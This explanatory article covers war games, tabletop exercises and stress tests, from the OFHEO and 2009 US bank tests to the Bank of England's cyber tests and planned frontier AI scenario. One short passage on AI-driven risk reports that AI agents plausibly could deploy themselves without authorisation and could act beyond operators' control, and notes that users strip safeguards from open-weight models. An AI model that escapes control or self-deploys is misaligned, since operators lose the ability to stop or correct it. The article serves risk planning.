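# War games and stress tests for anticipating AI-driven risks to finance, health and cybersecurity

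## What war games, tabletop exercises and stress tests are

War games, tabletop exercises and stress tests are methods for finding out how an organisation, or a network of organisations, would fare in a future crisis. Armies developed the oldest of them two centuries ago. Hospitals, banks and governments now use them too, and in 2026 financial regulators began adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

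The regulators acted because these models had become much better at attacking computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the newest ones could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks with little human help. On one hard test, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to do work that takes a human expert about 12 hours. Regulators had no series of past AI-driven crises from which to estimate the damage, so they had to use imagined ones.

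### Four tools and one payments outage

In an invented example, a bank's payment system fails at six in the morning on payday and stays down for 24 hours. People who want to prepare for such a failure can use four tools.

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an unfolding scenario without touching real systems. A facilitator might tell the bank's managers that customers' wages have not arrived and ask what they would do. The managers then discuss who may order the switch to the backup site, who rings the regulator and when, and whether wages come before house purchases if only some payments can go through. The discussion is good at exposing gaps in a plan, such as two executives who each thought the other had the authority to switch. It cannot show whether the backup site works, because nobody turns it on. Tabletops typically last four to eight hours, according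 to *Exercise Types*, a guide from the US hospital system Yale New Haven Health.

In a war game, players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and then deal with the consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) rejects an older NATO definition, roughly a simulation of a military operation under set rules and data, because it left out the players' decisions. NATO has since added those decisions, friction and feedback to its definition.

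In a payments game, one team would run a stricken bank and another its competitors. If the stricken bank can receive money but not send it, the competitors soon notice that whatever they pay in stays there, so they stop paying. Healthy banks then hold cash that others were expecting, and several banks run short. The first bank's outage plan may not mention any of this, because it results from two groups reacting to each other. If criminals caused the outage, a third team can play them and change tactics whenever the bank blocks a route of attack. According to the US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015), players often have to make decisions mid-game that they had not anticipated.

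War games and tabletop exercises are often hard to tell apart in practice. The US government's exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), classes both as discussion-based exercises, and many organisers use the terms interchangeably. A workable test is whether the players' choices change what happens to them next. If the facilitator presents the same events whatever the players decide, the exercise is a tabletop.

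A stress test uses a calculation instead of players to estimate how an institution or system would fare in a specified severe scenario, usually against a pass mark. The best-known kind measures banks' capital. *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026) describes one in which fracturing trade causes inflation to soar and UK output to plunge. For an outage, the pass mark is an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption to a service that the bank and its regulators judge bearable, which might be three days.

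Suppose the bank normally handles 2 million payments a day and can handle at most 2.5 million. After a day's outage it has a backlog of 2 million. New payments keep arriving at the usual rate, so it can clear only half a million of the backlog each day. Clearing it all takes four days, so normal service returns five days after the failure and the bank fails the test. If the outage lasts *L* days, the daily volume is *V* and the maximum capacity is *C*, the disruption lasts *L* × *C* / (*C* − *V*) days. The result is very sensitive to spare capacity. If the bank could handle only 2.2 million payments a day, the same outage would disrupt the service for eleven days. The stress test gives a precise answer, but that answer depends on the capacity figure, which may be a guess.

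A live technical test is the only one of the four in which something real can break. The bank's engineers might move payments to the backup site one Sunday night and time the switch. Or the bank might commission a threat-led penetration test, an authorised attack on its live systems modelled on real attackers. The Bank of England's framework for such tests, CBEST, is under revision to reflect attackers' new capabilities, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Emergency services run their own live tests, from drills of a single function to full-scale exercises with crews and vehicles moving in real time. Live tests produce the strongest evidence but cover the fewest scenarios, because some are too disruptive to try, such as cutting off a bank's customers for a day to see how they respond.

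The Ministry of Defence advises combining games with models, and the payments case shows why. The calculation needs a figure for how long the switch to the backup takes. The managers at the tabletop will offer one, probably from the plan, but the engineers on Sunday night may report a different one.

### Where the methods came from

Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, created the modern war game in the 1820s as a set of instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres. In 1824 the chief of the general staff recommended their *Kriegsspiel* to the whole army, and other armies copied it. In 1905 the British general J. M. Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had envisaged shipping the British army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34, by which time the Germans had won. In the 1950s researchers at RAND, a US policy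 research institute, applied the method to political crises, with teams playing governments. Bank stress tests developed separately. Large banks began testing their trading portfolios against market shocks in the 1990s, and international rules of 1996 required this of banks that used their own risk models. Supervisors later extended the tests to whole banks, most famously in the United States in 2009. The Prussian method is still in use, and not only in armies. General Carsten Breuer, who led the German government's Covid-19 crisis team, writes in the Bundeswehr's wargaming handbook that the team used it to think through the next wave of infections.

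Enthusiasts tend to exaggerate this record. The Ministry of Defence lists the Entente Cordiale among the results of Grierson's game, but Britain and France had signed it the year before. The ministry also quotes Admiral Nimitz, who told the US Naval War College in 1950 that pre-war games had foreseen everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. By Nimitz's account, officers had played that war repeatedly and in many different ways. The more versions people play, the more likely one is to resemble what happens, but nobody can say beforehand which one.

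### Designing an exercise

The designer first decides what the exercise is for. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised in 1966 that a game should aim mainly either to give people experience of making decisions or to give them information for real decisions. The two aims require different designs. The payments exercise should follow the existing plan closely enough for new staff to learn it if the aim is to train them, but it should test the parts of the plan that look weakest if the aim is to find out whether the plan is any good.

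The scenario comes next. It sets out what has happened, when, and what the players know about it. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) set RAND's exercises on AI crises 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that technology and politics had otherwise hardly changed. This keeps players discussing the crisis instead of debating forecasts. But it is a strong assumption for AI. The research organisation METR estimated in early 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every four months, a rate that would increase it about eightfold in a year.

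Scenarios are usually meant to be "severe but plausible", which means bad enough to strain the system but credible enough to plan for. Everyone passes a test that is too mild and learns nothing from it, while managers dismiss one that seems too far-fetched. The standard's weakness is that people tend to judge plausibility by what has happened before, which is a poor guide to a new technology. The Bank of England's governor, Bailey (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in July that frontier AI raises the standard because it is likely to make cyber attacks faster, more scalable and more complex. Bailey also wants tests to give more weight to many firms failing at once. This is called a common-cause failure when the firms fail because they depend on the same component or supplier. A day's outage at one bank might once have been severe enough for a test, but it is now reasonable to plan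 for a day's outage at four banks that share a software supplier.

In a reverse stress test, the designer avoids part of this difficulty by starting from failure and working out what scenario would cause it. The invented bank fails once normal service takes more than three days to return. Working backwards through the formula gives a critical outage of 0.6 days, a little over 14 hours. The designer then looks for events that could stop payments for that long, such as a corrupted backup, a supplier that shuts a shared service as a precaution, or a rushed security patch that engineers have to undo. This lets the designer show what a scenario would do before having to argue that it is plausible. Plausibility still has to be argued later, when the board decides which of those causes is worth spending money on.

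The choice of participants matters as much as the scenario. Smith and colleagues seat ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge. They deliberately mix AI specialists with officials who have no technical background, reasoning that nobody yet knows whose expertise an AI crisis would require. In a bank, getting people of the right rank to take part is harder than getting the right mix of expertise. If the chief executive sends a deputy, the exercise won't test how the chief executive would decide. HSEEP doctrine recommends reminding tabletop players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", which is sensible because people who fear blame will recite the plan rather than say what they would do.

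Injects are new pieces of information given to players during an exercise to move the scenario forward. In larger exercises, the controllers work from a timed script of injects called the master scenario events list. For the payments outage, the list might include three injects: at nine, two other banks report the same fault; at noon, a forged video of the chief executive starts to circulate; at three, engineers find that the backup holds the same corrupted data. Each of these forces the players to make a choice, which makes it more useful than an inject that only adds stress by making things worse.

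Adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' choices, and *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) treats it as central to a war game. If the bank apologises quickly and promises compensation, for example, someone or something has to determine how many customers leave anyway. A fixed rule might set the figure at 2 per cent, which is open and repeatable but ignores how good the apology was. An umpire can take the apology into account, but will also be influenced by their own views on customers. A computer model can simulate the outcome a thousand times, but if nobody built apologies into it, its results are no better than the rule. Mouat, who commands the UK's defence wargaming school, favours simple models and quotes the engineer F. W. Lanchester's point that a model too close to reality reproduces its mysteries without explaining them. Mouat also warns against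 players judging a game to be good because they won.

The tools differ most in how they measure results. A stress test produces a number that can be compared with a pass mark. In a discussion-based exercise, evaluators can only watch what people do and compare it with the plans and procedures. Smith and colleagues have notetakers record the judgements players struggled with, the capabilities they wished they had, and the response plans they found missing. They also ran one scenario four times with different groups, which helps to separate a real pattern from the opinions of one forceful participant. Four runs is still a small number, and the Ministry of Defence lists limited repeatability as a feature of war games.

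The last step is the after-action report, a written account of what the exercise found and what should change. US doctrine pairs it with an improvement plan, so that someone tracks each correction until it is done. The value of the rest of the process probably depends on this step. Grierson's figures led to new mobilisation plans in large part because one of the game's architects made sure that Parliament heard about them.

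### Three kinds of AI-driven risk

An exercise about AI needs one more decision, which is what the AI is doing in the scenario.

Human attackers can use AI to find flaws in software, write the code that exploits them and automate parts of a long intrusion. Cyber attacks were rising anyway. Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, cited over 200 nationally significant incidents in the UK in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. AI developers restrict access to their most capable models, but the Bank expects this to delay misuse more than prevent it. One reason is the spread of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot withdraw them. The Bank cites evidence that these models may be four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that users can often remove their safeguards easily.

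Institutions' own dependence on AI may also be a danger, even without an attacker. If several banks screen payments with the same provider's model, a failure at that provider affects them all. Trading programs can also contribute to herding, in which many traders or programs make the same move at once and amplify a fall in prices. The Bank of England told Parliament that its tests would focus on herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Another hazard is hurried patching, which can cause outages. AI now finds software flaws so quickly that firms must patch far more often. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

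An AI system may also act outside its operators' control, in ways nobody ordered. METR concluded in May 2026 that the agents in use inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means to deploy themselves without authorisation, though not robustly. This is the most speculative of the three risks and the one people have the least experience with, so it is better explored through games than calculations.

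*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) classifies the risks of general-purpose AI differently, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. An exercise is better if it separates unreliability from loss of control, because they call for different responses to what looks like the same payments outage. If a supplier's model has failed, the managers switch it off, call the supplier and wait for help along with other banks. If a human is attacking, they preserve evidence and expect another attack. If an AI agent is acting on its own, switching off one machine may not stop it, there may be nobody to negotiate with, and the AI tools the bank planned to use for recovery may be part of the problem.

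## The 2009 US bank stress test and the failed test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

US authorities ran two stress tests of capital around the financial crisis of 2008, so there is a record of how such tests performed in a real crisis. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac every quarter, and they kept passing until the government had to rescue them. Eight months after the rescue, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, published a test of 19 large banks, which helped restore confidence in them. Both tests use the same basic arithmetic.

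### From a scenario to a capital ratio

A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A capital stress test estimates how much capital would be left after a few bad years. The designer first sets a quarterly path for economic variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. Loss models then estimate how many borrowers would default under those conditions and how much the bank would lose on each. Other models estimate the income the bank would still earn. The capital left is the starting capital minus losses plus income. The tester divides this by the bank's risk-weighted assets and compares the ratio with a minimum, called the hurdle. In risk-weighted assets, a safe government bond may count for nothing, while an ordinary business loan counts in full.

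Suppose a bank has capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100. In the scenario it loses 7 and earns 2, leaving capital of 7. Its risk-weighted assets rise to 105, perhaps because struggling companies draw on their credit lines. Its capital ratio falls from 12 per cent to 7/105, or 6.7 per cent. This is just below a hurdle of 7 per cent, so the bank needs another 0.35 of capital to pass.

The result depends on small differences. If risk-weighted assets had stayed at 100, the bank would have met the hurdle exactly. It would also have passed if the modeller had put losses at 6.6 instead of 7, an error of about 6 per cent, which is far smaller than OFHEO's.

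### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

Congress created OFHEO in 1992 to supervise the two companies, which by mid-2008 held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. The law required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad housing and interest-rate conditions, plus 30 per cent for management and operational risk. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the stress test that set this requirement. When the test came into force in 2002, the economists Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag concluded, in a series called *Fannie Mae Papers*, that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters the rule was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion.

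*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) rebuilt the main part of the test to find out what had gone wrong. OFHEO had estimated its default model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, although lending changed a great deal afterwards. In the older data, borrowers who had put down less than 10 per cent of the price were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down more than 40 per cent. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Even with the true path of house prices and interest rates, the model predicted a two-year default rate of around 0.5 per cent for 2007 and 2008. The actual rate was about 2 per cent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 per cent in 2008. Re-estimating the same model every quarter would have roughly halved the errors after 2006.

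The scenario was also mild. OFHEO took its house-price path from the region around Texas between 1984 and 1993, which gave a fall of 11 per cent from peak to trough, compared with almost 18 per cent nationally after 2006. Frame and colleagues are fairly forgiving about this, since most forecasters missed the scale of the bust and a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it saved. They are more critical of the timing, because the scenario had prices rising by 2 per cent over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default.

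The law required the companies to hold capital equal to at least 0.45 per cent of the loans they guaranteed. The researchers then calculated when projected losses would have exceeded that minimum if OFHEO had used a better model, a harsher scenario or both.

| Default model | Minimum exceeded, OFHEO's house-price path | Minimum exceeded, actual path after 2006 | Projected loss at the rescue, OFHEO's path |
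|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% of loans |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables such as credit scores and local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 | 3.7% |

With the original model and scenario, the warning would have come in the quarter of the rescue. Either re-estimating the model or using the harsher scenario would have produced it nine months earlier, and combining the best model with the harsher scenario would have produced it two years earlier. The two-year figure overstates how well the method could have worked, because nobody in 2006 knew the path that prices were about to take. The results with OFHEO's own path better indicate what it could have known, though researchers choosing extra variables in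 2015 had a good idea which ones had mattered. The reconstruction also covers only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business.

Even the improved test implied, strangely, that the companies could have survived the same housing bust with no capital at all if it had arrived two years earlier. Frame and colleagues trace this to an assumption of "no new business", which meant that OFHEO tested only the loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not include them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to keep the assumption because any guess about future loans would be speculative. That was true, but leaving those loans out amounted to assuming they would do no harm.

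OFHEO had legal and political reasons to leave the model unchanged. The law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to reproduce the result, and OFHEO took this to mean every equation and parameter. Any material change then had to go through public consultation, clearance by other agencies and republication. A change would also have annoyed two companies that spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. Frame and colleagues conclude that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise. Disclosure also let the companies take risks that the model missed, though Frame and colleagues do not measure how much the companies did so.

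### The 2009 test of 19 banks

The Fed and two other supervisors began the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP) in February 2009, during the crisis. The 19 banks tested held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system, and more than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists worked on the review, according to Bernanke (2009), *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. The supervisors used judgement, whereas OFHEO had applied a fixed formula. They gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan, let them argue for different rates, and checked their answers against the supervisors' own benchmarks. For credit cards, the range in the harsher of two scenarios was 18 to 20 per cent over two years, and the supervisors' final figure was 22.5 per cent.

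In that scenario the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in 2009 and 2010, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The two-year loss rate on loans would be 9.1 per cent, higher than US banks had suffered at the worst of the 1930s. Each bank had to finish 2010 with Tier 1 capital, a broad measure that includes some preferred shares, above 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Common equity, the part that absorbs losses first, had to be above 4 per cent.

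The calculation for the invented bank also works with the Fed's totals. The 19 banks started with $412.5 billion of common equity and $7.8 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 5.3 per cent. Their projected losses were $599 billion, of which they had already recognised $64 billion when they bought other lenders. Income and reserves would cover another $363 billion. The remaining $172 billion would come out of capital, reducing the common equity ratio to about 3.1 per cent, ignoring taxes, dividends and changes in risk-weighted assets. By the same arithmetic, Tier 1 capital would still be 8.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The banks therefore had enough capital in total, but too little of it was common equity.

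On these totals the gap to the 4 per cent hurdle is about $72 billion. The Fed put the shortfall at $185 billion, spread over ten banks, largely because one bank's surplus cannot cover another's shortfall. This is a good reason to publish results for each bank as well as for the system. By the time the results came out, asset sales, conversions of existing shares into common equity and better than expected revenues had reduced the amount still needed to about $75 billion.

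Supervisors normally keep such findings confidential. The Fed published its method in April and each bank's results in May because it thought uncertainty about the banks was doing damage. But publishing a shortfall in a crisis can start a run on the bank, and supervisors who fear a run have a motive to find small shortfalls. The government dealt with this by offering capital. Banks with a shortfall had a month to write a plan to fill it and six months to carry it out, preferably with private money. They could also apply for bridge capital from the Treasury, in the form of shares convertible into common equity. By November the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009).

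It is hard to say how much of the recovery in confidence came from the test results and how much from the government's capital backstop. Barr (2025), a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009, gives the backstop a big role in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, and Frame and colleagues call it critical. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2014) found from share prices that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short. The results showed them by how much, and shares fell at banks whose capital gaps were larger than expected.

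### Silicon Valley Bank and the risk outside the scenario

The Fed made the tests annual after 2009, and large banks built up much more capital. Silicon Valley Bank still failed in March 2023. It had taken deposits from technology companies, and most of those deposits were too large to be fully insured. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

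The bank had never taken the Fed's test. It had grown so quickly that, under the rules, its first test would have been in 2024. Banks in the lowest of the Fed's four categories for large banks still generally take the test only every other year, so 22 banks took part in 2025 and 32 in 2026, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

An earlier test would probably have missed the problem. The Fed's main scenario was a deep recession in which interest rates fell, and falling rates make bonds worth more. In the 2026 scenario, too, the yield on ten-year government bonds drops by 1.8 percentage points. That is a reasonable assumption about recessions, but it would make a bank with Silicon Valley Bank's portfolio look safer in the scenario than in ordinary times. A capital ratio also doesn't show whether depositors will stay. In 2024 the Fed ran a separate analysis in which rates rose and banks'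 funding came under strain, but the results had no effect on capital requirements. The Fed was still working on another review of the failure in September 2025, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025).

### Do banks learn to pass?

Banks have a reason to study a test that sets their capital requirements every year. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that the losses projected for banks in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated. Predictable results help a bank plan, but they give investors little new information and let the bank work out which assets the models project smaller losses on.

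This became the main argument against a plan to publish the Fed's models in full. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would buy risky assets whose losses the models underestimate, and would use temporary hedges that they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks did this, they would crowd into the same assets, and the test would create a new risk to the system. Barr also expected the models to become steadily more lenient, because banks would object to every model that raised their requirements and stay silent about those that were too lenient. The models that the Fed proposed for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to $115 billion. The Fed said that changes to its revenue model would largely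 offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, since the revenue model relied partly on the industry's own estimates.

Other supervisors have been less worried about gaming. Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, conceded in 2018 that some firms might trade solely to improve their results, but said examiners could guard against this by watching their portfolios, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Bowman, who now holds the post, has argued that disclosure would not undermine the test, the ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports. She has also complained that the programme has had "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility", and no meaningful way to appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Banks have a fair grievance if a model they cannot see raises their requirements sharply from one year to the next. But none of these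 supervisors gives a measure of gaming. Barr says the Fed accepted in its own proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much. OFHEO's experience supports Barr on stale models, but it is weaker evidence about gaming.

### US practice in 2026

In the 2026 test, all 32 banks stayed above the minimum common equity ratio of 4.5 per cent. The scenario had unemployment reaching 10 per cent, share prices falling by 58 per cent and commercial property prices by 39 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the banks would lose almost $708 billion in total and that their common equity ratio would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent. The fall was smaller than in recent years.

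These results changed no bank's capital requirements. Normally the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio determines how much extra capital it must hold, but in February the Fed froze those buffers until 2027 and left its models largely unchanged for the year while it considered public comments on them. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that the freeze was the stagnation that public comment was bound to cause. The one-year delay is much shorter than OFHEO's decade, but it came about in a similar way.

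The Fed's board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will now invite comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two tests. The Fed expects this to make requirements about half as volatile without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Banks with large trading books will also face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count.

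Averaging two years of results delays the full effect of a rise in risk on a bank's buffer. If a bank's projected fall in capital goes from two percentage points one year to four the next, its buffer will reflect a fall of three. De Lucchi argues in the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) that averaging reduces volatility but not fragility. Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital and keep it as a flexible way for supervisors to look for weaknesses. Banks would then have less reason to game the test, but a bad result would no longer automatically require them to hold more capital.

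## The Bank of England's cyber stress tests and its plan for frontier AI

A bank with plenty of capital can still be unable to make payments if criminals lock its computers, and a capital test would not detect this weakness. The Bank of England has therefore run separate tests of cyber attacks and other operational failures since 2022. Its 2027 test will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter.

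### What the tests measure

The main measure is time. In March 2021 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the UK financial system, set an impact tolerance for payments and settlement, the final exchange of money and securities after a trade. In *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, Bank executives Breeden and Mackinnon (2023) give the standard as payment by the end of the "value date", the day on which a payment is due. The invented bank whose payment system failed on payday was allowed three days, a much looser limit, and would miss the committee's standard on the first day.

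Time alone is a crude measure of harm, since a late wage payment usually does more harm than a late refund. In October 2025 UK regulators observed that the most mature firms also consider the value and volume of what an attack would disrupt, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE FCA and PRA joint publication effective practices cyber response and recovery* (2025). Customer confidence matters too but is harder to measure, because a bank can calculate how many payments it would miss but can only guess how many customers would then move their money elsewhere.

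The committee's tolerance applies to the whole financial system. Firms also had to set tolerances for their own important services and be able to stay within them by March 2025. That requirement is separate from the stress tests, which have no pass mark.

### From an outage to a financial crisis

An outage can threaten financial stability through operational, financial and confidence channels, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

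The operational channel is the most direct. If one bank fails to deliver the bonds it has sold, the buyer cannot pass them on to its own customer, who may have promised them to someone else. Customers cannot always switch to another provider, because many services banks sell one another are complex and made to order.

Late payments cause losses and cash shortages through the financial channel. A firm that does not receive what it is owed has to borrow or sell assets to pay its own bills. The damage can also start outside finance. If an attack stops a retailer's systems for long enough, the retailer loses income and may miss a loan payment.

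The confidence channel can affect banks that are working normally. Customers who see one bank's payments fail may not know whether theirs is next, and they can easily move their money as a precaution. The Bank of England expects this danger to be greatest when nobody can judge the scale of an attack as it happens. Customers have less information during a cyber attack than Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had, who could read about the problem they were fleeing in the bank's own announcement.

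These channels reinforce one another. A bank that needs to borrow because of late payments will find loans harder to get if lenders suspect that the attackers have reached it too.

### CST22: payments to the wrong people

The Bank announced its first test, CST22, in December 2021 and invited systemically important firms and some smaller ones to take part. In the scenario, an attacker with help from an insider alters payee details at two firms at once, so that retail payments go to the wrong accounts. Staff discover and confirm the attack outside business hours. The Bank told participants to assume that the attack had succeeded, whatever their defences. Firms worked through the scenario as a desktop exercise and could adapt the details to their own systems as long as they kept it equally severe.

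Corrupted data is in some ways worse than an outage. A firm recovering from an outage aims to restart as soon as possible, but after an attack on its data it first has to find out which records are right, and a quick restart may send more money to the criminals. The Bank therefore wanted to know how quickly firms could identify what kind of problem they had, and what would happen to financial stability if they missed the payment deadline.

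The results led the Financial Policy Committee to revise its tolerance in March 2023. The committee now recognises that forcing payments through by the deadline may do more harm than missing it, and that a firm may be unable to restore its service until another organisation, such as a payment system operator, has recovered. Both changes are sensible, but they make the tolerance harder to use as a pass mark, because a firm that misses the deadline can now argue that it was right to wait or had no choice.

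Breeden and Mackinnon distinguish two ways of limiting the damage. A contingency is another way of making the payment, such as rerouting it through a different payment system. A mitigant makes the missing payment less harmful, for example by giving customers emergency cash or a larger overdraft. An overdraft can largely replace a wage that hasn't arrived on payday, but a bank needs a process that can extend thousands or millions of overdrafts at once. Breeden and Mackinnon also wanted common rules across the industry so that customers would not be confused about what they could get.

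Rerouting depends on spare capacity in the fallback system, just as clearing the invented bank's backlog did. It also depends on clean data, because a second payment system would carry a corrupted instruction too. Breeden and Mackinnon expected payment systems and other market infrastructure to be the main source of clean records, and urged firms to automate comparing records before they needed to do it. They also advised firms to write adaptable public messages in advance and to agree on who could make decisions for the industry at night if its usual committees were too slow.

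### CST24: when to disconnect

The second test, CST24, covered wholesale settlement, in which financial institutions exchange money and securities. Participants modelled a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). They supplied data and then discussed their responses in workshops.

A suspected attack is a good test of judgement because firms have to decide whether to cut their links to a system before they know whether anything is wrong with it. Cutting a link can keep an infection out, but it also stops every transaction that would have used the link, including those that would have helped to contain the crisis. If many firms cut their links at once, a decision that is prudent for each of them could stop the market, even if the attack reached only one firm or never happened.

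Reconnecting is also difficult, since each firm needs some assurance that the other is clean. The Bank advised firms to explore keeping a reduced connection, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025). This might mean a channel that carries only a short list of checked payments. The Bank also wanted staff across the business to understand the choice. An engineer can see the risk of staying connected but may not know which markets depend on the link.

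Some participants decided to process no transactions during the disruption. One reason was that a partial service would make it harder to reconcile their records afterwards. Another was that firms thought the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how they treat customers, might consider it unfair to put some customers' payments ahead of others. The FCA replied that prioritising payments to protect financial stability was unlikely to break its rules, and that "rigidly processing payments in the order they were submitted" was more likely to do so.

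The order in which the invented bank clears its backlog affects how many payments are late and for how long. After the one-day outage, the bank had 2 million payments waiting, 2 million new ones arriving each day and the capacity to process 2.5 million a day. If it takes the oldest payments first, the backlog delays many of the next three days' payments too, so 5 million are late in total, each by about a day. If it takes each day's new payments first, only the original 2 million are late, but some of them wait four days. The total delay is the same in both cases, and normal service returns on the same day.

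Suppose that one payment in 20 is critical to financial stability. If the bank works through the queue in order, 250,000 critical payments miss their date. If it puts critical payments first, only the 100,000 from the day of the outage miss theirs, and the bank can send those within about an hour of restarting. This takes no extra capacity, but the bank has to know beforehand which payments are critical and believe that it is allowed to put them first.

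Participants were good at modelling scenarios and responding to them, but did not fully understand the tolerance the committee had set three years earlier or how a disruption could lead to financial instability, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*. The Bank also warned that the staff who would first speak to customers might not know their firm's contingency procedures or the industry's joint response plan. It published a planning tool for tracing how an outage affects financial stability, and a list of ways to make a scenario more severe.

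### CORST26: when everyone's supplier fails

In July 2025 the Financial Policy Committee approved wider aims for the series, which the Bank renamed the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, or CORST. Future tests can go beyond payments and settlement. The Bank will invite all systemically important firms in rotation, and participation remains voluntary.

CORST26 concerns the failure of a cloud provider. The Bank launched it in April 2026, aligned it with an industry simulation called SIMEX26, and plans to publish findings in summer 2027. A cloud failure is a common-cause failure, because banks that have never dealt with one another may rent computing power and storage from the same provider. Disconnecting from an affected competitor would not help them. They could not repair the fault themselves, and the provider might have thousands of other customers asking for help.

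The revised tolerance fits this case awkwardly. It allows for a firm that cannot recover before a third party does, so a long cloud failure might make every bank recover late without any of them being at fault. This is fair to the banks but does not help their customers, which is why the authorities need powers over the supplier.

Parliament has given the Treasury the power to designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which brings the services it provides to finance under the regulators' oversight. The rules have been ready since November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The Bank invites institutions it does not regulate to join its tests as observers and advisers. A supplier in that role can tell banks how long its recovery should take, but the test will not establish whether that estimate is right.

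### Parliament asks for an AI stress test

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It said the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year.

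Sarah Breeden, by then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April, and the committee published her letter two weeks later, Reuters reported. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge, citing surveys of firms, meetings with their risk officers, a public-private AI consortium and work with other countries' regulators. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests, but gave no date for a test that would include them. The Bank was also analysing how AI investment might affect the economy and markets, and studying whether AI trading agents would herd.

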